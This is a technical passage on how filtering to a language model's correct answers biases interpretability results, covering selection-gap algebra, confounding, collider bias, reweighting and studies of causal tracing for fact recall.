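A patching experiment uses at least two prompts per example, and a strict filter keeps an example only if the model answers all of them correctly. If a model answers 70% of prompts correctly and its errors are independent, the filter keeps 0.7² = 49% of pairs and 0.7³ ≈ 34% of triples. Errors on similar prompts probably aren't independent, since whatever makes one version hard may make the other hard too. At 70% accuracy, the filter could keep anywhere from 40% of pairs, if the model never fails both prompts, to 70%, if it always fails both or neither.

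On MIB's addition questions, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B scored 96%, Gemma-2 2B 65% and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B 37%. Mueller and colleagues found the same accuracy on the altered versions of the questions. If errors on the original and altered versions were independent, keeping only the pairs in which a model answered both correctly would leave about 92%, 42% and 14% of pairs, respectively.

Accuracy on the original prompts can be a poor guide to how much a filter removes. MIB includes two kinds of multiple-choice question. The colour questions contain their own answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the science questions come from a grade-school test called ARC. Mueller and colleagues altered both kinds by moving the right answer to another position, replacing the labels A to D with random letters, or doing both. The last two columns of the table show what share of examples would remain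 if the filter required right answers on the original and all three altered versions. One is the share if errors are independent, and the other is the highest share the accuracies allow.

| Questions and model | Original | Answer moved | Random letters | Both changes | All four right, independent errors | All four right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 94% | 90% | 98% | 76% | 90% |
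| Colour, Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 100% | 70% | 74% | 52% | 70% |
| Colour, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 52% | 60% | 31% | 52% |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | 93% | 93% | 86% | 85% | 63% | 85% |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 2B | 79% | 78% | 57% | 55% | 19% | 55% |

Qwen answers every original colour question correctly, but a filter requiring correct answers on all four versions would remove at least 48% of the examples. The remaining questions are those Qwen can answer even with unfamiliar letters. One method located the position of the right answer in Qwen with 100% success in its best layer, but that figure covers only the questions that passed the filter. Qwen might handle position differently on the others.

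The number of examples a filter removes can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the prompts. GPT-2 small's two very different error rates on indirect objects came from different sets of prompts, but Mueller and colleagues scored Llama-3.1 8B in two ways on the same prompts. The model produced the right name as its next word in 71% of sentences, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 100%. A filter based on the next word would therefore remove 29% of the sentences, and about half of the pairs if errors were independent, while a filter based on the choice between names would remove none. Mueller and colleagues consider that next-word scoring more closely matches the requirement for locating concepts, and that the choice between names more closely matches their circuit measures.

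### Other kinds of filter

"We filtered the data" can mean several things, and not all of them remove wrong answers. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) reviewed 18 papers from a neighbouring field that studies chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In that field, "faithfulness" refers not to circuits but to whether the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. They measured how far a correctness filter shifts a score, and they also recorded which examples each analysis in the reviewed papers counted in its final result.

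| Filter | Example from the review | Can the final sample include wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Only correct responses to Putnam competition problems, in a search for shortcuts | No |
| Agreement | Only questions that a model answers the same way with and without written reasoning | Yes, if both answers are wrong |
| Response to a hint | Only questions on which a hint switches the model's answer to the one hinted at | Yes, if the hint is wrong |
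| Benchmark construction | Only reasoning in which human raters marked every step correct | Yes, because the filter applies to the source material and not to the tested model's answers |
| Training data | Only correct answers in the training pool | Yes, because the test set is separate |

An agreement filter can bias a result even though it keeps some wrong answers. It favours questions that the model can answer without writing anything down, and the written reasoning may have had little influence on those answers.

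Pan and Pan classified analyses rather than whole papers, because one paper can use several samples. For example, one of the 18 papers used only correct answers for questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but a balance of right and wrong answers for mathematics problems. Another averaged its main measures over every reasoning sample. A researcher who cites a paper with several samples as precedent for dropping wrong answers needs to say which analysis they mean. Pan and Pan warn that their review doesn't estimate how common each filter is, since they didn't sample papers systematically. It is even weaker evidence of how common these filters are in research on circuits.

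### A check on circuits for animacy

Punzo and colleagues compared circuits found on two filtered samples, which is a useful check but does not test the effect of dropping failures. They studied how four models distinguish animate agents from inanimate causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". They scored each sentence as the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things and events. A model passed a pair if the score was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

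Each of the four models passed between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 pairs. For each model, Punzo and colleagues found a circuit using 500 of the pairs that model passed and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the search on the 3,076 pairs that all four models passed. In the table, overlap is defined as in the comparison of Pythia circuits, and faithfulness is measured on pairs not used for discovery.

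| Model | Pairs passed | Connections, own pairs | Connections, shared pairs | Faithfulness, own pairs | Faithfulness, shared pairs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4,734 | 16,806 | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,371 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4,300 | 12,017 | 8,836 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

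When Punzo and colleagues reran the search on different examples from a model's own pairs, the overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0. So for three of the models, switching to the shared pairs changed the circuit no more than drawing a new sample did. Qwen's overlap was lower mostly because its two circuits differ in size. With 12,017 and 8,836 connections, they can't overlap by more than 0.74. The comparison shows that the circuits don't depend on each model having its own favourable examples, which matters when comparing circuits between models.

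This is a weak test, because the shared pairs make up 65–72% of each model's own pairs. It also can't show what happens on failures, because both samples contain only successes. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't explain failures or estimate how common the mechanism is in the full dataset.

All four models passed 3,076 of the same pairs. If they had failed independently, they would have shared only about 485. The models tend to fail on the same pairs, which suggests that the filter removes particular kinds of sentence rather than a random half of the data.

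The model may recognise animacy even in some of the pairs it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores 1.0 on "The bridge was inspected by the" and 0.2 on "The bridge was flooded by the". Changing the verb lowers the score, as it should, but the pair fails because the second score is still positive. The model may favour nouns for people after any such sentence. A circuit found on the successes might work equally well on this pair. The researcher could check this with the existing per-pair faithfulness formula, which needs only a difference between the clean and corrupt scores and so applies to many of the pairs that the filter removed.

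## Calculating how much the correct-only filter changes a result

A researcher who has measured every example can calculate the selection gap exactly from the model's accuracy and the rates at which a property occurs among right and wrong answers. Pan and Pan give the formula for studies of written reasoning, but it is ordinary algebra and applies equally to circuits and components.

### The selection gap formula

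Let C be 1 if the model answers an example correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the example has the property under study and 0 otherwise. For instance, A could be 1 when ablating a particular attention head changes the model's answer.

The rate of A in the full sample is its average, E[A], and the model's accuracy is P(C = 1), which equals E[C]. In the correct-only sample, the rate of A is the share of examples that are correct and show A, divided by the share that are correct, or E[AC] / E[C]. The selection gap, Δ, is the correct-only rate minus the full-sample rate:

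Δ = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A]

Putting both terms over the same denominator gives:

Δ = (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C]

The top line is the definition of the covariance of A and C, which is positive if A tends to occur with right answers and negative if it tends to occur with wrong ones. Therefore:

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

An equivalent form is easier to use. Let p be the accuracy, a₁ the rate of A among right answers and a₀ the rate among wrong answers. The full-sample rate is the weighted average p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. Subtracting it from a₁ gives:

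Δ = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)

The gap is the error rate multiplied by the difference between right and wrong answers.

For example, GPT-2 small got 20.3% of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's indirect object prompts wrong. Sentences about keys made up 1.3% of the prompts it got right and 68.9% of those it got wrong. The gap is 0.203 × (0.013 − 0.689) = −0.137, so the filter lowers the share of keys sentences by 13.7 percentage points.

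In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read the written reasoning of four language models and judged whether it appeared to reflect how the model reached its answer. They accepted 605 of the 790 pieces of reasoning that led to right answers (76.6%) and 189 of the 393 that led to wrong ones (48.1%). Analysing only the right answers would give an acceptance rate of 76.6%, compared with 67.1% for the full sample. The filter therefore raises the result by about 9.5 points, which is the error rate (33.2%) multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, or 0.332 × (0.766 − 0.481).

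Both formulas also work for measures that take other values, such as logit difference, if a₁ and a₀ are averages. The faithfulness ratio f is a ratio of averages, so a researcher has to calculate it on the full and filtered samples separately and subtract. Filtering can lower f. For example, the invented circuit from the discussion of MIB's measures has logit differences of 1 and 1 on two prompts where the full model has 3 and −1. If the empty model scores 0 on both prompts, f is 1 on the full sample. Dropping the prompt the model gets wrong leaves a circuit score of 1 and a model score of 3, so f falls to 0.33.

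### The size and sign of the gap

The gap is zero if the model answers everything correctly, because the filter removes nothing. It is also zero if A is equally common among right and wrong answers. Otherwise the gap can be positive or negative, but it can't be larger than the error rate. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences, so dropping the others could change a rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

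The gap can be small even when right and wrong answers differ greatly. At 99% accuracy, it is only 1 point if A occurs in every right answer and in none of the wrong ones. The correct-only figure is then a good estimate for the full sample, but it doesn't measure how often A occurs in wrong answers.

Survey statisticians use the same algebra for people who don't respond to polls. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applies a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

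error = ρ × √((1 − s) / s) × σ

Here s is the share of the population in the sample, ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. When the sample is the model's correct answers, s is the model's accuracy and the error is the selection gap. Chooi studied a survey of 60,000 Americans taken before the 2024 presidential election. It included 4,222 people from Texas, but its estimate of Donald Trump's vote share there was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 19 people.

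Gathering more prompts doesn't reduce the bias from a correct-only filter either. With ten times as many prompts, the accuracy and the gap stay about the same, while the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. For a given correlation, though, a correct-only filter biases a result much less than non-response does. The Texas respondents were about 0.04% of the state's voters, which makes the square-root term about 52. For a model with 50% accuracy the term is 1, and at 80% it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.004 is enough to spoil a large poll but would shift a correct-only result by at most 0.2 points at these accuracies.

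### Bounds when nobody measured the wrong answers

Many studies measure A only on right answers, so a reader knows p and a₁ but not a₀. Since a₀ must lie between 0 and 1, the full-sample rate must satisfy:

p·a₁ ≤ E[A] ≤ p·a₁ + (1 − p)

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with bounds of this kind whenever outcomes are missing. The gap between the lower and upper bounds equals the share of unobserved outcomes, which here is the error rate. If a model is 80% accurate and 90% of its correct answers show A, the full-sample rate is between 72% and 92%. Each model tested by Punzo and colleagues passed fewer than half of the animacy sentence pairs, so the bounds on any rate for those sentences would be more than 50 percentage points apart.

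A researcher needs further assumptions to narrow the range. The strongest is that the data are missing at random, which here means that A is as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones. The full-sample rate in the example would then be exactly 90%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is especially hard to defend when A describes part of the process that produces the answer, because a failure in that part could have caused the wrong answer.

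A weaker assumption, that A is no more common among wrong answers than among right ones, gives a range of 72–90%. This assumption may be reasonable for a component that seems to help the model, but it would be badly wrong for the keys sentences.

### Difficulty confounding

A and C can be correlated because both depend on how hard the prompt is. Suppose a researcher has 500 easy prompts and 500 hard ones. The model answers 90% of the easy prompts and 30% of the hard ones correctly. A occurs in 80% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones. Within each group, A is equally common among correct and incorrect answers.

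| Prompts | Number | Correct | Show A | Correct and show A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 200 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 420 |

The rate of A is 60% in the full sample and 420 / 600 = 70% in the correct-only sample. Easy prompts make up half of the full sample and three-quarters of the correct-only sample, and this difference accounts for the whole gap. Comparing prompts of equal difficulty would remove the gap.

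If hard examples show A more often, the gap is negative. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found this pattern when testing whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took solutions that led to right answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model relies on the written steps, the corrupted one should lead to a wrong answer. Gemma-2 9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics (where its accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8% accuracy) and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks (57.9% accuracy). The mathematics problems used a different type of corruption, but switching to the type used elsewhere raised their rate only to 6.5%.

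Jia and Mu tested only the 7,691 of 11,390 questions that the model had answered correctly. This filter changes the share of questions from each dataset. If every question counts equally, that change alone lowers the overall rate from 29.9% to 28.2%, even if wrong and right answers would have had the same rate within each dataset.

They argue that their conclusion about difficulty still holds because the filter biases every difficulty level in the same direction. But the size of the bias also depends on the error rate, which was 13.5% for the mathematics problems and 42.1% for the harder reasoning tasks. If the reported rates are accurate, the bounds are 3–17% for the mathematics problems, 17–42% for MMLU and 24–66% for the harder tasks. The difference between the easiest and hardest datasets would therefore remain even in the worst case, but the difference between MMLU and the harder tasks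 might not.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports a similar trend for medical questions, with a correlation of 0.41 between a question's difficulty and a score for how much the reasoning drives the answer. Only 23 of the 150 questions were hard, so the paper treats the trend as exploratory. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. On easier tasks, the probes could identify the model's final answer early in its reasoning, well before a monitor could work it out from the text. On harder tasks, the probes and the monitor improved together. This suggests internal measures can also vary with difficulty.

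The judgements collected by Shen and colleagues mostly showed the opposite pattern. On logic questions, the experts rejected 18% of the reasoning for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. All of these papers are about whether written reasoning is faithful, but difficulty would lower the selection gap for some of their measures and raise it for others. Researchers therefore can't assume that a correct-only filter always makes a model look better.

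### Collider bias

A filter can also create an association between two variables that are unrelated in the full sample. This can happen when researchers select their sample by the value of a third variable that the first two both influence, which *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* calls a collider. Correctness is a collider whenever a model has two ways of reaching the right answer.

Suppose a model can answer a question by calculating or by recalling a memorised answer. Each route is available on half of the prompts, independently of the other, and either is enough for a right answer. Out of 100 prompts:

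| | Recall available | Recall unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation available | 25, all correct | 25, all correct |
| Calculation unavailable | 25, all correct | 25, all wrong |

The model answers 75 prompts correctly, and calculation is available on 50 of those, so calculation's share rises from 50% in the full sample to 66.7% in the correct-only sample. The formula gives the same gap. The error rate is 0.25, and calculation is available on 66.7% of right answers and 0% of wrong ones, so the gap is 0.25 × 0.667, or 16.7 points. Recall's share rises by the same amount.

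The filter also makes the two routes look connected. Among correctly answered prompts, calculation is available on half of those where recall is available and on all of those where recall isn't. The correlation between the routes is 0 in the full sample and −0.5 in the correct-only sample. A researcher who sees only correct answers might conclude that calculation takes over when recall fails. The researcher could avoid this mistake by disabling recall on prompts where both routes are available and checking whether the components that calculate become more active.

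Unlike difficulty confounding, this bias remains when all the prompts are equally hard.

### Pan and Pan's arithmetic experiment

Pan and Pan measured the selection gap directly, using arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier values. A short problem might be S1 = 4 + 3, S2 = S1 × 2, S3 = S2 − 5, with the answer 9. They gave each model the original problem and recorded whether it answered correctly (C). They then replaced one intermediate value, for example by stating that S2 is 20, and gave the model the edited problem. A is 1 if the model found the new answer, here 15. A program calculated the right answer to every edited problem, so they could measure A whether or not the model had solved the original.

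Pan and Pan tested four deployments whose accuracy was below 100%, two of Zhipu AI models and two of DeepSeek models. A deployment is a model as served by a particular provider. They use the term because models served under the same name behaved quite differently on two services.

| Deployment | Problems | Accuracy | A, full sample | A, correct-only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
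| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of the 1,000 original problems. It solved the edited versions of 299 of those 515 (58.1%) and 208 of the other 485 (42.9%), so its full-sample rate on edited problems was 50.7%. Analysing only the problems it originally solved therefore raises the rate by 0.485 × (0.581 − 0.429), or 7.4 points. If Pan and Pan had tested only the edited versions of those 515 problems, they could have said only that the full-sample rate was between 29.9%, if GLM-5.3 solved none of the other 485 edited versions, and 78.4%, if it solved all of them.

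Only the gaps for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash are statistically significant on their own. The four deployments combined give strong evidence of an association between A and C, and the association remains significant without GLM-5.3 (p = 0.025). The samples for the other two deployments were too small to detect gaps of 2 points. Pan and Pan also report a gap of zero for two models that answered everything correctly, but this adds no evidence because the formula always gives zero in that case.

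The filter also changed the order of the deployments. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the highest rate of the four on the full sample but the third highest on the correct-only sample. The top three correct-only rates are within a point of each other, far less than their sampling error, so the change in order is weak evidence about the models. It still illustrates that a comparison between models can depend on the filter.

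To see how much of the gap was related to difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that they could edit. GLM-5.3's results were:

| Operations | Problems | Accuracy | A, full sample | A, correct-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92% | 94% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 38% | 41% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 43% | 50% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32% | 40% |
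| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55% | 61% |

Accuracy falls as the number of operations rises, so the filter keeps a larger share of the short problems. One-operation problems make up 11.5% of the full sample and 16.7% of the correct-only sample. Weighting each group's full-sample rate by its share of the correct-only sample gives an average of 53.8%, compared with 50.7% for the full sample. The change in the mix of groups therefore accounts for 3.1 points of the 7.4-point gap, or 42.8%. The other 4.2 points arise because, within most groups, GLM-5.3 did better on the edited problem when it had solved the original.

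The 42.8% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 27–69%, and it depends on the measure of difficulty. When Pan and Pan grouped the problems by how much the edit changed the right answer, 26.6% of the gap lay between groups. Neither percentage measures how much of the gap was caused by difficulty.

The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 55% of the edited versions of the longest problems, a higher share than for problems with three to eight operations. Pan and Pan suggest that chance or the structure of the longest problems might explain this. Another possibility is that supplying an intermediate value makes a problem easier, since the model no longer has to work it out.

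Pan and Pan posed the edited version as a separate problem, so A measures whether the model can solve a related piece of arithmetic. They did not edit the model's own reasoning or measure any internal component. A model that is good at a certain kind of problem will tend to solve both versions, which alone could produce a positive gap. The experiment shows that a correct-only filter can shift a behavioural measure by several points, but not how far it would shift the faithfulness of a circuit. All four results also come from arithmetic, because the logic problems Pan and Pan tried were too easy to produce enough errors.

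The experiment didn't test collider bias either. The problems were designed to include a suggested answer, which was correct in 72% of cases and stayed the same after the edit. A model that copied it could get the original problem right without calculating and then fail the edited one. Pan and Pan detected no copying in the main runs, but some may have occurred, because their detector would miss a model that silently copied a correct suggestion.

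They also tried to fit the gaps with an idealised model of two routes, similar to the example of calculation and recall. Let r be the share of cases in which the model relies on its reasoning and s the share in which a shortcut is available. If either route always succeeds and only reasoning responds properly to the edit, the gap is:

Δ = r(1 − r)(1 − s) / (r + (1 − r)s)

With r and s both at 0.5, this gives the 16.7 points of the earlier example. When fitted to GLM-5.3's accuracy and full-sample rate, it predicts a gap of 47.7 points, but the observed gap is 7.4. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, it would require a shortcut to be available in a negative share of cases, which is impossible. This simple version of the collider explanation therefore doesn't account for the results.

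In separate tests, Pan and Pan induced copying. When they told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong, it did so in all 12 cases and got all 12 wrong, so a correct-only filter would have removed them. When pushed to copy the suggestion, GLM-5.3 did so in 5 of 50 problems. All five suggestions were right, so the filter would have kept them. These tests were small and exploratory, but they illustrate how a filter can keep only the shortcuts that produce correct answers.

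### Reweighting the correct answers

Some researchers correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of example that the filter tends to remove. Inverse-probability weighting gives each right answer a weight proportional to 1 divided by the estimated chance that the model gets an example like it right. In the invented difficulty example, an easy right answer has a weight of 1 / 0.9 and a hard one 1 / 0.3, so the 450 easy answers count as 500 and the 150 hard ones also count as 500. The weighted rate of A is (360 / 0.9 + 60 / 0.3) / 1,000 = 60%, the same as in the full sample.

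The method works there because A and C are unrelated within each difficulty level. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) states the general condition that selection must not depend on the missing outcomes once the recorded variables are taken into account. GLM-5.3's results don't meet this condition if the only recorded variable is the number of operations. When Pan and Pan weighted its right answers by the accuracy for each number of operations, the estimate fell from 58.1% to 55.5%, which removed 34% of the gap between the original estimate and the true value of 50.7%. Assuming instead that accuracy changes smoothly with the number of operations gave 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap.

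Adding more variables could improve the estimate, but a researcher who hasn't measured the wrong answers can't tell when the adjustment is good enough. Weighting also fails completely in the example of calculation and recall, because the model always answers wrongly when neither route is available. The correct-only sample therefore contains none of those prompts, and no weight can restore them.

Medical researchers face similar problems when test results are missing. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that simulates the selection process along with the disease. In 1,000 simulated surveys, it estimated infection rates more accurately than weighting did. When no results were missing, the two methods agreed. For one round of a real survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Munich, they gave estimates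 of 5.96% and 6.70%, but the true rate is unknown. The simulation method depends on a correct description of how selection works, which for a language model would mean already knowing why the model makes mistakes.

### Measuring every example or reporting both figures

Interpretability researchers usually have an advantage over pollsters because they still have the wrong answers. Pan and Pan recommend measuring A on every example whenever possible, since the full-sample rate then needs no correction. If a study has a reason to focus on right answers, they recommend saying so and reporting both the correct-only and full-sample rates where researchers can estimate them. Reporting the accuracy and the separate rates for right and wrong answers is even more useful, because readers can then calculate the gap and see where it comes from.

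Even when every example is measured, it is unclear what A means for those the model got wrong. In Pan and Pan's experiment, the deployments solved the edited version of 38–51% of the problems they had originally got wrong. Some of these solutions may reflect sound reasoning after an earlier slip, and others may be coincidence. Pan and Pan counted unusable responses as failures, and leaving them out lowered GLM-5.3's gap from 7.4 to 7.1 points and DeepSeek-v4-flash's from 6.0 to 5.1.

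Some measures, such as whether patching restores the right answer, make no sense for wrong answers. A study that uses one can only describe the right answers, and bounds on a full-sample rate would be meaningless. If the measure does make sense but takes too long to run on every wrong answer, a researcher can run it on a random sample of them. With 100 wrong answers drawn at random, the standard error of a₀ is at most 5 percentage points. At 80% accuracy, the formula multiplies a₀ by the error rate of 0.2, so this adds at most 1 point of standard error to the full-sample rate. Without those measurements, the bounds would be 20 points apart.

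## Checking whether the correct answers come from one mechanism

The selection gap formula compares right answers as one group with wrong answers as another, but the right answers can come from different mechanisms. In the earlier example of calculation and recall, the model could solve a third of the correctly answered prompts only by calculating, a third only by recalling and a third either way. An average over all of them describes neither mechanism. A researcher who drops wrong answers to isolate a working mechanism therefore still has to check that the remaining prompts share one. Research on how language models recall facts shows how an average can hide the difference.

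### Causal tracing and the 2022 finding

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers record its activity and the probability of "Seattle".
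2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", as it enters the model. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activity at one layer and one token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activity carried information the model needed.

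Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every layer and token, then averaged over 1,000 prompts. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed.

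To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer had little effect. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy it to the end of the prompt.

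Meng and colleagues chose the 1,000 prompts by having GPT-2 XL continue sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of facts they had built, and keeping only the texts in which it named the right answer before any other capitalised word. One trace in their appendix differed from the average in that no group of MLP layers at the subject stood out. The model seemed to guess from the word "performing" in the prompt that a musician played the piano.

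### How the model got 1,209 facts right

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, report that the 2022 conclusion rested on 1,209 known facts, and examine how GPT-2 XL might have got them right. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling where Lindgren was born or only inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name.

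They looked for two shortcuts. To detect prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and checked whether the original answer was still among the model's top ten predictions. To detect name bias, they asked the model which city or country a person's name is common in, and again looked for the answer in the top ten. The checks flagged 510 of the 1,209 facts: 335 for prompt bias only, 155 for name bias only and 20 for both.

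They also estimated whether the model was likely to have memorised each fact, using Wikipedia page views as a measure of the subject's popularity. About 365 subjects scored below 1,000, their cut-off for probable memorisation. Combining their counts gives:

| Popularity score | Possible shortcut | No shortcut found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
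| No score | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

Only 478 facts, or 40%, passed both checks. Even these may include lucky guesses, because Saynova and colleagues needed several wordings of a prompt to test whether an answer was stable, and CounterFact has only one prompt per fact. But a flag shows only that a shortcut was available. The name check flagged most of the prompts about people, but a model can know where somebody was born and also associate the name with that country.

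Some facts looked doubtful for other reasons. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the right answer more likely. Several of these prompts were about a person's religion, and their wording led the model to answer "Islam" whoever the subject was. Eight prompts, such as "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", contained the word "not". GPT-2 XL completed this one with "medicine", which matched the answer in the dataset but made the sentence false.

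### Three criteria and four scenarios

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets, called PRISM, for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They sorted predictions by three criteria:

- Fact completion: the prediction has to be the right type of answer, such as a place name after "was born in".
- Confidence: the prediction has to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. They treated a prediction that appeared for only one paraphrase as a guess.
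- No reliance on shortcuts: the prediction has to pass the prompt and name checks and share no text with the subject, and the subject has to be popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact.

These criteria define four scenarios. Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 examples of each. They also used attention knockout, in which they stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across nine neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the prediction fell. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

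| Scenario | Examples | Where restoring MLP activity mattered most | Largest fall after cutting attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% |
| Guesswork | Obscure subjects, with a prediction that appears for one paraphrase | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a stable prediction that matches one shortcut | No single place | Little or none |
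| Exact recall | Popular subjects, with a stable and correct prediction and no shortcut found | Middle layers, last token of the subject | 80% |

The pattern that Meng and colleagues had reported was pronounced in exact recall but did not appear clearly in any other category. This supports their 2022 account of how the model recalls a memorised fact, but not its extension to every fact the model gets right. Causal tracing on both Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

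The knockout results also qualify a 2023 study by Mor Geva and others, which used the same method on CounterFact. That study found a 60% fall after cutting attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and a 45% fall after cutting attention to the rest of the prompt in the early layers. In PRISM, cutting attention to the rest of the prompt caused a smaller fall than 45% for exact recall and a slightly larger one, 50%, for guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures were averages over both scenarios.

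The heuristics group was also a mixture. Saynova and colleagues separated the two main shortcuts and found that cutting attention to the subject slightly lowered the probability of predictions that relied on the name, but clearly raised the probability of predictions that relied on the rest of the prompt. Averaging these two effects had made the subject look almost irrelevant.

### The mixed sample

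Saynova and colleagues tested a mixed sample of 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. Causal tracing again showed a peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. A researcher who saw only this average would have drawn the 2022 conclusion about the whole sample, although 67% of the examples were heuristics or guesswork, which did not support it when analysed separately.

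One possible reason is that the model gives higher probabilities to facts it recalls, so those probabilities can fall and recover by more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise lowers the probability of a recalled answer from 60% to 10%, and restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 30 percentage points. The probability of a guessed answer falls from 6% to 1% and recovers half a point. If a third of the answers are recalled and the rest are guessed, the average recovery is about 10 points, and recalled answers account for 97% of it.

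Saynova and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each indirect effect by the total effect, which puts every example on the same scale. In the invented sample, recalled answers recover 60% of their loss and guessed answers recover 10%, so the average is 27%, still well above the 10% recovered in most examples. In the real mixture, normalising weakened the peak but did not remove it.

The mixture wasn't limited to correct answers. It included invented people, who have no true birthplace, and many wrong guesses. For example, GPT-2 XL placed the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin, in Russia. Applying the result to correct answers means assuming that a lucky guess involves the same computation as an unlucky one. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Saynova and colleagues also say that reproducing the earlier result with a mixture does not prove that the original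 sample was a mixture.

Their sorting has other weaknesses. The shortcut filters missed 1,771 stable predictions that GPT-2 XL made about invented subjects, including some that linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. The model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist, so it must have used some other cue. Results within a scenario also depended on the model's confidence, with the last token of the prompt mattering more for low-probability predictions. The exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 distinct facts and involve well-known subjects, while the heuristics examples involve invented ones. Some of the difference between the two may come from how familiar the names are.

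### Later studies of fact recall

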